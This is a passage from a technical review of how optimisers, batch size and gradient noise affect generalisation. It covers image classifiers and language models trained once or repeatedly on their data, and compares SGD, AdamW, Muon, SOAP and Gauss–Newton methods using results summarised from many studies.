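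The theory requires no noise, but the rule's main test, on a small ReLU network, used batches of 256 after an initial period of SGD. Validation loss fell in both phases, but sharpness fell only after the switch to the rule. In networks whose weights were scaled differently, the rule consistently increased sharpness, so its effect depends on the parameterisation as well as the step size.

### How much the architecture selects

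A more basic question is how much any optimiser adds to the architecture's inductive bias. If most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on unseen data, good generalisation depends little on noise or on a particular preconditioner.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) tested this by finding perfect fits without gradients. One of its methods drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. Another changed the weights step by step and kept the changes that helped. The resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD.

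These experiments had to use very few training examples. If a random network's answers on a two-class task were like coin flips, fitting 10 examples would take about 1,000 guesses, and fitting 30 would take about a billion. Real networks do better than coin flips on simple tasks, but guessing is still infeasible for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The results show that gradients aren't necessary for generalisation on tiny tasks, but they provide little evidence about the last few points of accuracy on large ones.

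In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) estimated the outcome of random sampling instead of carrying it out, which let them use larger training sets. In one of their main tests, they trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits divided into two classes and recorded the labels each network gave 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of labels. They compared how often SGD produced each set with the estimated probability that random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two were strongly correlated, so SGD mostly found the functions that the architecture already made likely.

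The estimates relied on a Gaussian-process approximation, which treats the network as very wide, and 100 test images are too few to reveal small differences in accuracy. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) note that Mingard and colleagues separate why networks generalise at all from how to improve one that already does. The architecture may explain most of why networks generalise, while the optimiser still matters for improving them.

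In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared randomly drawn networks with SGD-trained ones, using very small training sets that both kinds fitted perfectly. Making the networks wider improved generalisation under SGD but not under random sampling, so the benefit came from training. Making them deeper worsened generalisation in both cases, which suggests that the architecture was responsible.

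SGD therefore provides some benefit in wide networks that random sampling doesn't. The comparison can't show whether this benefit comes from minibatch noise or simply from following the gradient, since full-batch gradient descent also differs from random sampling. It also doesn't test whether a second-order method would provide the same benefit.

Das and colleagues tested how the size of the starting weights affected different optimisers on a larger task. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam, AdamW and Muon, using the same initial learning rate of 0.001, 300 epochs and ten random seeds per setting. With batches of 128, SGD's test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, even though training accuracy was above 99.5% throughout. Test accuracy varied by 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

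This shows that optimisers can reach very different solutions from the same starting weights, and the preconditioned methods were more reliable here. But the learning rate was far too low for SGD. Batch normalisation may explain why this hurt SGD so much more. When batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights by 25 leaves the normalised output unchanged but divides the gradient by 25. Each SGD step then changes the weights by 1/625 as much relative to their size. Adam's step doesn't shrink with the gradient, so its relative change falls only to 1/25.

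Running SGD for 5,000 epochs barely reduced its dependence on the starting weights. A learning rate of 0.01 with a strong L2 penalty cut the variation across starting weights to 0.3 points. A standard SGD recipe, including a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, eliminated the variation and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

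## Language models trained once through their data

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers trained on the same examples dozens or hundreds of times. Language models usually go through most of their pretraining text only once, because there is so much of it. The model then has no fixed training set to overfit, so any benefit of minibatch noise or harm from preconditioning has to arise in some other way.

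### What a fresh batch estimates

Let θ be the weights before a step and g the gradient on the next batch. If training has never used that batch, θ doesn't depend on it, and

average of g over possible batches = gradient, at θ, of the expected loss on new data.

When a language model trains once through its data, each step is an unbiased estimate of the step that would most directly reduce expected test loss. If the data is repeated, this stops being true after the first pass, because the weights already depend on the examples.

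Suppose a model predicts a single number w with loss ½(w − y)². The labels average 0 in the long run, but the training set contains only 0.5 and 1.5. Repeated training on these two labels takes w to 1, where their gradients cancel and training stops, although the gradient of the expected test loss there is still 1. Gradients from fresh labels also average 1 at that point, so training on fresh labels would move w back towards 0.

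The loss on a new batch, measured before the model updates on it, is also an estimate of test loss. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) therefore uses it as a stand-in for generalisation error. Measured this way, the generalisation gap averages zero for every optimiser.

Language models trained once through their data are also not over-parameterised in the sense used so far. The widely used Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, and no model can predict text perfectly, so single-batch gradients never vanish. The noise persists throughout training, as in the label-noise models, and could in principle keep moving the weights towards flatter regions.

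Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that weight decay, an explicit regulariser, can still improve the results of one-pass training, so they warn against concluding that such training needs no regulariser. The loss surface also still has many regions, and noise could determine which one training enters.

### Noise without a benefit

Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes on three tasks, using both fresh and repeated data for each. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of about five million CIFAR-like images, and GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text from the C4 collection. The third task used ImageNet, which is too small for a long single pass, so they imitated one with ten epochs of randomly altered images. For the repeated-data runs, they cut the datasets to 50,000 CIFAR-5m images, about 100 million C4 tokens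 and a tenth of ImageNet.

With repeated data, the test loss fell faster at first with large batches but then levelled off, and small batches eventually reached a lower loss. This matches the older image results. With fresh data, runs with larger batches had better test performance at any given number of steps.

A larger batch uses more data per step, so its lead alone proves little. Small batches also lost their late advantage when the data stopped repeating, which is more informative. The experiments could detect this advantage, because the same networks showed it on repeated data.

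### Does noise change the path?

Large batches could do better in one pass because they lead to a different, better region, or because they follow the same path as small batches with less noise. Vyas and colleagues call the second explanation the "golden path" hypothesis. They prove a version of it for quadratic losses, showing that if the noise has the same strength everywhere, the average weights follow the noiseless path exactly and the noise only adds to the expected loss.

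For the loss ½w², with a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1, the noise eventually adds 0.026 to the average loss. A batch eight times larger cuts this to 0.003. After a switch to the larger batch, the excess over this new level shrinks by 19% per step, so almost all of it is gone within 20 steps. If real training works like this, raising the batch size partway through should make the loss drop quickly and then continue as if the batch had always been large.

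This is roughly what happened when they trained GPT-2 small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to 512 at the same learning rate. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted in time. The noisier run had made less progress along the same path. In the reverse experiment, switching to smaller batches raised the loss at once, and it then followed the small-batch curve.

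Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the next test compared their outputs using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. For example, predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.2 apart. A network switched from small to large batches differed from a large-batch network with the same loss about as much as two large-batch networks with different random seeds differed from each other. A network that stayed on small batches differed more from the large-batch network.

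This is good evidence that, at the scale of GPT-2 small, noise earlier in training has little lasting effect on a model's average predictions. The weights still differ between runs, and the comparison could miss differences that are rare in ordinary text or that appear only after further training.

The result is compatible with the hidden gradient penalty that Smith and colleagues derived. Their analysis also covers a single epoch, but the penalty is relative to the loss on the particular examples in that epoch. With fresh batches, the first step changes the second batch's gradient by −ηH₂g₁, where g₁ is the first batch's gradient and H₂ is the second batch's Hessian. Because the batches are independent, this averages to −ηH∇L, where L is the expected loss on new data and H is its Hessian. Gradient descent on L produces the same change, so noise does not affect the average weights to second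 order in η, although slower drifts like those in the label-noise models remain possible.

A later experiment on larger models found that noise had a small effect. *Nexus* (2026) proposes a training method meant to improve downstream results at the same pretraining loss. It also compares AdamW with batch sizes of 128 and 256 on models with one and three billion parameters. The smaller batch showed a favourable implicit bias, mainly early in training. But its loss ended more than 0.02 higher and its benchmark scores were worse, so the bias did not compensate for slower optimisation. All other settings stayed fixed, so retuning them might have narrowed the gap.

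### Gauss–Newton in 54 steps

If noise has little benefit in one-pass training, a second-order method can use very large batches without losing useful regularisation. Abreu and colleagues tested the limits of this approach by training transformers with 45 and 150 million parameters on C4 using full Gauss–Newton, which includes curvature between layers as well as within them.

They never stored the curvature matrix. Each step worked as follows:

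1. Replace the network by its first-order expansion around the current weights, and the loss by a quadratic approximation. The minimum of this simpler problem is the Gauss–Newton step.
2. Search for that minimum with Muon, using small batches of 128 sequences for the larger model.
3. Measure the real loss after the full step and after four shorter versions of it, down to a quarter of the length, and keep the best.

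With 1,024 tokens per sequence, one Gauss–Newton step on 240 million tokens takes about 1,800 inner Muon steps. Abreu and colleagues suspect that even this many steps didn't reach the exact minimum, because the choice of inner optimiser and its starting point still affected the results. Stopping before the minimum has an effect similar to damping, so "full" here means that the method uses the whole matrix, without necessarily inverting it exactly.

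The main comparison was of the number of steps each method took to reach a validation loss of 3.25, after a short AdamW warm-up shared by all methods. The batches were so large that enlarging them further would hardly have reduced the existing optimisers' step counts. The last column gives the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps to loss 3.25 | Total tokens |
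|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | About 860 | 35 billion |

The layerwise version, which ignores curvature between layers, took only 1.4 times as many steps as the full method and used fewer tokens because its batch was smaller. SOAP also treats layers separately, so most of its disadvantage must come from how it approximates curvature within each layer. Another variant kept the exact cross-entropy loss instead of the quadratic approximation and did no better, which suggests that approximating the loss more accurately would help little.

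Taking fewer steps did not reduce the total computation. The Gauss–Newton and SOAP runs in this comparison took 15 to 30 days, while AdamW and Muon took two or three days. Abreu and colleagues report a slowdown of about 1.5 times for their implementation. In their tests with a fixed amount of data, however, the 150-million-parameter models needed 6 to 20 hours on one GPU with the standard optimisers and one to three days on four GPUs with Gauss–Newton. They present the method as a way to find out what better approximations could achieve, not as a practical optimiser.

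Gauss–Newton needed fewer steps, but its final model was no better than one trained by AdamW with small batches. When every method had the same three billion tokens, Gauss–Newton and SOAP performed similarly at batch sizes up to four million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW stayed above 4.4. But AdamW with batches of 1.2 million tokens reached 3.4, slightly better than Gauss–Newton's large-batch result. Using curvature information therefore prevented most of the harm that huge batches do when data are limited.

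The method's design also limits its final loss. Its inner Muon steps work on an approximation of the network, so Abreu and colleagues treat the loss from ordinary Muon, run on the real network with the same small batches, as the best their method could reach.

These runs didn't stall, unlike the image classifiers that Buffelli and colleagues trained with minibatch Gauss–Newton. A batch of 240 million tokens contains more predictions than the language model has parameters, so a step can't fit it perfectly at the expense of other data. Buffelli and colleagues' RevMLPs had 147 million trainable parameters and saw only 1,024 images per batch. In the language-model runs, the incomplete inner search and the choice of step length also made it harder to overfit a batch. Wadia and colleagues' theory also suggests little harm here, since under it second-order methods lose important information mainly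 when parameters outnumber examples.

### How noise changes Adam's preconditioner

The full Gauss–Newton results don't imply that curvature always beats gradient statistics. Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, compared the two using preconditioners that are diagonal either in the network's own parameters, as in Adam, or in the eigenvectors of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which SOAP approximates. They also varied the noise, from full batches to batches of one example.

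The squared gradients that Adam averages include minibatch noise. Full batches have no such noise, so Adam's steps depend on the sign of each gradient entry and not its size. With very small batches, the noise variance usually makes up most of the average.

In linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the average squared gradient of a single example in any direction is between 2 and 6 times the product of the current loss and the curvature in that direction. Adam with a batch size of one therefore divides the gradient by roughly the square root of the curvature, up to a factor that depends on the loss and is the same in every direction. Liu and colleagues call the curvature method that does this GN^(−1/2), and they call ordinary Gauss–Newton, which divides by the curvature itself, GN⁻¹.

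With full batches, Adam can do better than either version. For example, in a regression with 100 features that always equal one another and 100 independent ones, all with mean square 1, every diagonal entry of the curvature matrix is 1. A diagonal Gauss–Newton method therefore leaves the gradient unchanged and behaves like gradient descent. The identical features together create a curvature of 100, which limits the learning rate to 0.02. The error in each independent feature's weight shrinks by at most 2% per step, so halving it takes about 34 steps at best. Adam scales each gradient entry by that entry's size, so the two groups effectively get different learning rates.

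The full Gauss–Newton matrix would remove this problem. However, Liu and colleagues also constructed a non-convex classification problem in which Adam with full batches converges faster than GN⁻¹, even in the right coordinates. Gauss–Newton needs a small learning rate there to avoid diverging at the start, and if the rate can never increase, progress near the solution is slow. The proof doesn't cover methods that search for the best step length at each update, which may be why the result is compatible with the fast training in the previous experiment. Abreu and colleagues found such a search essential.

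Small fully connected networks behaved as the theory predicts on four tasks, including CIFAR-10. With small batches, Adam and GN^(−1/2) behaved very similarly in both coordinate systems. With full batches, Adam also outperformed GN⁻¹ when training a transformer on a synthetic regression task. Liu and colleagues expect the small-batch equivalence to hold in large-scale training but have not tested it there.

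These results concern training speed, but they also matter for comparisons of generalisation. Changing the batch size changes what Adam's preconditioner measures, so experiments that vary the batch size under Adam, such as the GPT-2 runs by Vyas and colleagues, don't isolate the effect of noise. Srećković and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size on the gap between Adam and SGD to gradient noise, and argue that several existing theories of the gap can't explain this effect.

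### Muon and SOAP at large scale

Researchers have now tested the approximate methods on models of practical size. Essential AI trained models with up to four billion parameters on web text and Python code, and compared how many tokens AdamW and Muon needed to reach the same loss. AdamW always needed more, and the ratio of its token count to Muon's did not shrink as batches grew to 16 million tokens. On web text, models with one, two and four billion parameters all needed about two billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a loss of 3.2.

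In 2026, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models at a much larger scale, one with 30 billion parameters on three trillion tokens and one with 72 billion on one trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, or experts, so they use only three billion and eight billion parameters per token, respectively. The table shows average benchmark scores in per cent.

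| Model | Optimiser | Tokens per batch | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 25 million | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 50 million | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 75 million | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 74.6 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
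| 72 billion | Muon | 50 million | 74.9 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

At the same batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW in every category, and tripling the batch size did little harm. In the larger model, Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW despite using twice the batch size, and it scored better on everything except maths. Differences of a point or less may be due to chance. The runs with larger batches began at two million tokens per batch and increased the size in stages, so early in training they had more noise than the batch sizes in the table would produce.

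Most of the weights in these models are also trained on much less than the full batch. With 6 of 128 experts active per token, each expert in the 30-billion-parameter model receives about 1.2 million of every 25 million tokens. Only the shared layers train on the full batch. Batches of this size might work less well for a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights.

SOAP had to be modified before it worked at this scale. Its standard code updates the eigenvectors only about every ten steps and doesn't use the current gradient to compute them. With large batches, the preconditioner therefore lagged behind the rapidly changing gradients. A model with 621 million parameters had loss spikes but recovered, while a dense model with eight billion diverged. Updating the eigenvectors at every step, with the current gradient included, removed the spikes. A better estimate of gradient covariance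 stabilised training further. The resulting version, KL-SOAP, kept a slightly lower loss than Muon on another 30-billion-parameter model, in a comparison that covered batches of up to about 100 million tokens.

Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the typical size of the updates, instead of tuning every optimiser separately, and they left the small constant ε untuned for all three. The dispute over Adam showed how much such choices can matter, so small differences between Muon and SOAP deserve little weight. Still, the results give no sign that stronger preconditioning harms generalisation in one-pass training.

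### Features at the same training budget

Loss on new text from the same source measures only one kind of generalisation. Two models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently when users fine-tune them for other tasks or give them unusual inputs.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters on at least twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. The models trained with Muon predicted text with artificial typing errors better than those trained with Adam. They also had lower perplexity after both groups were fine-tuned with Adam on three instruction datasets.

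To explain this, Ruan and colleagues measured how many directions the models' internal features use. Their measure, effective rank, takes each direction's share of the total squared strength and computes the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The average effective rank over the layers of the smaller GPT-2 was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. More varied features could help with fine-tuning.

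The experiments matched training budgets rather than losses. Muon usually reaches a lower pretraining loss with the same budget, and that alone could improve later results. The comparison at equal loss is theoretical and covers a one-layer classifier whose inputs combine a component shared by related classes with one specific to each class. At any given training loss, Muon separates the correct class from its strongest competitor by a wider margin than Adam does. Its margin is also wider than gradient descent's, unless the loss is extremely small. This shows that models with equal loss can differ in robustness, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the GPT-2 models would remain at equal loss.

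### Rare classes and rare words

An average loss can also hide poor performance on rare cases. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) studied this with imbalanced data in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. Like Dragutinović and colleagues, they found that simplified Muon learns strong and weak components of the data at the same speed, while gradient descent learns the strong ones first. When each class has its own component, the weak components belong to the rare classes.

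In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. By the time simplified Muon has completely fitted the rarest class, gradient descent with the same learning rate has gone 32% of the way to fitting the most common class and only 18% of the way for the rarest. Normalising the gradient's length speeds up gradient descent, but it still fits common classes faster. In the linear model both methods eventually reach the same solution, so Muon's advantage on rare classes depends on stopping early. One-pass training often does stop before the loss has levelled off.

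Practical Muon also learned rare cases better than SGD on a range of image and text tasks, but its results against Adam were mixed. Adam did better than Muon on the least accurately classified group in MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the two did about equally well on a set of celebrity photographs. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, small transformers trained with Muon learned both rare and frequent tokens faster than those trained with Adam.

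Vasudeva and colleagues used balanced learning to explain why Muon can generalise better than SGD. The evidence doesn't support a general advantage for Muon over Adam, which also enlarges the steps for rare features, but by a different method.

### A ranking that reverses after fine-tuning

Comparing Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that pretraining loss is an incomplete measure. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports on models with 30 to 600 million parameters, pretrained on between 150 million and 154 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on two sets of maths problems, a set of general instructions and a set of texts about music. The study involved nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

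Fine-tuning improves a model's performance on a new task but can worsen it on the kind of text used in pretraining. Li and colleagues therefore measured the loss on both after fine-tuning. They varied the fine-tuning learning rate and optimiser to find the best trade-offs between the two losses for each pretrained model.

Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data tested. Its models also had a better trade-off after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW's models had the better trade-off when there was more. For models with 60 million parameters and one of the maths datasets, Muon's trade-off was better after 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, and AdamW's was better at the larger amounts tested.

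The reversal came sooner in larger models. On the same maths dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter (9.6 billion tokens in total) for the smallest model and at 10 (6 billion in total) for the largest. This was partly because, as models grew, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank and its models forgot more than AdamW's for the same fine-tuning loss.

Li and colleagues also found the reversal when they selected pretraining settings for the best outcome after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss, so the choice of settings doesn't explain it. The fine-tuning optimiser didn't put Muon at a disadvantage either, since they fine-tuned the models pretrained with Muon using both Muon and AdamW, but those pretrained with AdamW using only AdamW.

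One suggestion is that models trained with AdamW become more resistant to disturbance. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The proposed measure of resistance, the margin-to-spread ratio, is the correct token's logit minus the average of the other logits, divided by their standard deviation. If the correct logit is 8 and the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio means that small random changes to the logits are less likely to push a wrong token above the correct one.

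Li and colleagues calculated this ratio after a single training step for a simple memory that stores facts as pairs of random vectors in one matrix. When the number of facts is large compared with the vectors' dimension, gradient descent has a higher ratio than Muon. Its relative advantage grows with the number of facts and approaches 3π/8, or about 1.18. Longer simulations showed the same trend, with gradient descent moving from behind Muon to ahead of it as the number of facts increased.

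The theory uses gradient descent in place of AdamW, so it can explain the experiments only by analogy. Measurements on the real language models give it some support. Muon's models had the higher ratio after little pretraining and AdamW's had it after more, though the reversal may not have happened at the same point as in fine-tuning.

Ruan and colleagues found that models trained with Muon fine-tuned better, but they measured only performance on the new task. A model can learn a new task well and still forget more of what it learned earlier, so both findings can be right. The amount of pretraining data and the choice of task also affect which optimiser performs better.

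Both optimisers used minibatches of fresh text, so overfitting a fixed training set can't explain the reversal. The reversal is strong evidence that preconditioning affects what a model learns in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture. The trend with model size suggests that the effect could matter for much larger models, but the largest in the study had 600 million parameters. NVIDIA's benchmark results don't show whether it does, because they measure its models after pretraining and not after fine-tuning on a new task.

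## Language models trained repeatedly on the same data

One-pass training protects a language model from overfitting only until developers run out of new text. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. Developers with more compute than they need for one pass can repeat the text, enlarge the model or do both. From the second pass on, a large enough network can memorise particular documents instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

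### Overfitting returns

Kim and colleagues trained language models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They first used the usual weight decay of 0.1. Repeating the text helped for a few epochs, but then the loss on held-out text rose. Larger models also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each.

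The larger model has seven parameters per training token, 140 times the ratio set by the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. These models are therefore far closer to the over-parameterised image classifiers of earlier sections than ordinary language models are.

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs, usual weight decay | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs, tuned weight decay |
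|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With it, each model could train for twice as many epochs, and larger models again did better. The loss closely followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. This formula gives a loss of 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, compared with about 3.75 for the best model with the usual weight decay.

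The one-number model from the previous section shows how weight decay can help. Its two training labels were 0.5 and 1.5, the long-run average was 0, and repeated training took w to 1. With weight decay λ, gradient descent ends at 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 0.24 for λ = 3.2. Strong decay helps here only because the long-run average is zero, the value towards which decay pulls w. A plausible reason why it works in language models is that many documents reinforce a common pattern during each pass, while only one document reinforces its own peculiarities, so decay erases more of the peculiarities than of the common pattern.

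### Batch size with repeated text

Kim and colleagues chose a small batch size from a single-pass test and then kept it fixed. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026), Min varied the batch size for models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on one billion unique tokens. Every run used AdamW, and Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each batch size. The table gives the best validation loss, with the number of epochs in brackets. Each sequence has 4,096 tokens.

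| Sequences per batch | 153 million parameters | 474 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Not run | Not run | 3.017 (20) |
| 32 | 3.350 (88) | 3.113 (32) | 3.001 (20) |
| 64 | 3.332 (112) | 3.093 (32) | 2.977 (20) |
| 128 | 3.341 (72) | 3.101 (40) | 2.998 (16) |
| 256 | 3.360 (48) | 3.102 (32) | 3.037 (12) |
| 512 | 3.416 (40) | 3.136 (24) | 3.124 (8) |

A batch size of 64 was best for every model. For the largest model, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the loss by 0.147, which cuts perplexity by 14%. Min repeated part of the sweep for that model on three separately drawn sets of text. A batch size of 64 was best each time, and results for the same batch size had a standard deviation of at most 0.003.

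With batches of 64, the best 1.5-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same text matched one trained in a single pass over six to eight times as much unique text.

In the original large-batch experiments, it was hard to tell whether large batches generalised worse or had simply taken too few steps. Min's training losses help to distinguish these explanations. With batches of 512, the largest model at first had a higher training loss than with batches of 64, as expected with an eighth as many steps per epoch. Later its training loss fell below that of the small-batch model, but its validation loss remained higher and rose from 3.124 after 8 epochs to 3.198 after 12. Slow optimisation can't explain this higher validation loss, because the large-batch model already fitted the training text better.

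This is good evidence that small batches reduced overfitting, but batch size affects weight decay and Adam's preconditioner as well as noise. AdamW applies weight decay at every step, and smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. At the selected settings and the peak learning rate, decay alone would shrink the weights to 32% of their size over one epoch with batches of 64, but only to 75% with batches of 512. The search covered stronger decay for the larger batch and didn't select it, so weak decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

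### Why even smaller batches did worse

Early in training, the largest model had similar training losses with batches of 16 and 64. Later, the smaller batch gave a lower training loss but a higher validation loss, which is the opposite of what we might expect if noise prevents overfitting. Min concludes that the additional steps taken with the smaller batch eventually caused overfitting.

The selected learning rates also suggest that batches of 16 added no more noise per epoch than batches of 64. When noise dominates the gradient, Adam's steps are roughly η in size whatever the batch size, so the random movement over an epoch has a variance proportional to η² times the number of steps. Batches of 16 need four times as many steps as batches of 64, but their best learning rate was half as large, so the two effects cancel. By the same estimate, batches of 512 added at most half as much noise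 as batches of 64 at the settings that gave their best result. The result for batches of 16 therefore neither confirms that too much noise is harmful nor rules out a benefit from noise.

### Other regularisers reduce the benefit

Min next made three changes to the training recipe:

- **Repacking.** Each epoch combined the documents into new sequences, so the model saw the same text in different contexts.
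- **Weight tying.** The model used a single matrix both to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens.
- **Embedding decay.** Weight decay also applied to that matrix.

The new recipe lowered the largest model's loss from 2.977 to 2.946 with batches of 64 and from 3.124 to 3.030 with batches of 512, shrinking the gap between the two batch sizes from 0.147 to 0.084. With batches of 512, repacking alone lowered the loss to 3.064, which was most of the improvement, while repeating the same batches in the same order raised it to 3.205.

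For the two smaller models, the best batch size moved from 64 to 128. Min's explanation is that once other regularisers have reduced overfitting, small-batch noise has less overfitting to prevent, while larger batches still give cleaner gradients. Shallue and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with label smoothing on ImageNet. In Min's experiments, larger batches also worked better when there was more unique text, as expected if small batches help by reducing overfitting.

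The same pattern would appear if small batches reduced overfitting for some reason other than noise. Min therefore tried to give large-batch training the benefits of small-batch noise. Adding structured noise to the gradients caused repeated gradient spikes and never produced a stable run. Reducing the batch size during training didn't improve the trade-off between training time and validation loss, and neither did training several copies from a shared checkpoint and merging their weights.

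The most promising substitute was DiLoCo, in which several workers each take many steps on their own batches before combining their changes. It raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, by about 1.7 to 3.1 points over the better of two ordinary runs with the same number of steps. But it did not consistently lower validation loss.

These failures leave the noise explanation unproved but don't refute it, because an unstable run is weak evidence about what the right kind of noise would do. Artificial noise can also fail to reproduce the relevant effect. In Geiping and colleagues' image classifiers, it worked much less well than a penalty on the differences between batch gradients. Training a language model with large batches and that penalty would be a more informative test.

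### The price of small batches

Training with small batches takes longer because the steps must run one after another. When Min allowed the 1.5-billion-parameter model the equivalent of 8,000 steps, a larger batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss. With the equivalent of 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion unique tokens, and estimated that the near-optimal recipe would need about 214 epochs and more than 20 years. Min calls this estimate illustrative because it goes far beyond the measured range.

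This weakens the argument that second-order methods are useful because they tolerate large batches. That tolerance is valuable in one-pass training, where a larger batch reduces quality only slightly. With repeated text, a large batch may speed up training but increase overfitting. Min tested only AdamW, so the best batch size for Muon or SOAP could be different.

### What repetition costs

How soon overfitting begins depends on the model's size as well as the amount of text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs on web text. They compared each with a model of the same size that had processed the same total number of tokens, all of them fresh. The extra loss from repetition approximately followed

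0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U,

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters, including those that represent tokens, and U the number of unique tokens. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, which makes results comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters trains for four epochs on 500 million unique tokens. Then z = 3 × 100/500 = 0.6, and repetition raises the loss by about 0.012 bits per byte compared with one pass over two billion fresh tokens. With 16 epochs, z is 3 and the increase is about 0.066 bits per byte compared with one pass over eight billion fresh tokens. Doubling the model's size doubles z, but doubling the number of unique tokens as well restores its original value.

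The formula measures the penalty for lacking fresh data, so another epoch can still help when the penalty is positive. Chai and Xiong found that a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of new text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when models processed up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

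On a fixed set of one billion unique tokens, larger models reached their lowest loss in fewer epochs. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 8 for 252 million and 4 for 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs for web text stayed close to 4.

These counts depend heavily on the training recipe. With the same amount of unique text, Min's 153-million-parameter model kept improving for 112 epochs, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 20. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and their models in this size range trained on larger batches than Min's best runs. They acknowledge that regularisation could change the constants in their formula. The exponent also changed in another of their experiments, so the formula is a better guide to the direction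 of the effect than to its exact size.

Showing the model each portion of the text several times in a row raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repetitions across epochs. It also nearly eliminated the gap between the loss on held-out text and on text the model had trained on. A regulariser can therefore narrow the generalisation gap while making predictions worse.

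### Muon and AdamW on repeated text

Most of Chai and Xiong's runs used Muon for the main weight matrices. As a check, they compared Muon with AdamW on a model of about 59 million parameters. Each of the 12 runs processed 3.2 billion tokens, so runs with more epochs used less unique text. The losses are in bits per byte.

| Epochs | Unique tokens | Muon | AdamW | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
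| 1 | 3.2 billion | 1.113 | 1.153 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 1.6 billion | 1.115 | 1.154 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 800 million | 1.124 | 1.158 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 400 million | 1.161 | 1.189 | 0.028 |
| 16 | 200 million | 1.280 | 1.283 | 0.003 |
| 32 | 100 million | 1.868 | 1.761 | −0.107 |

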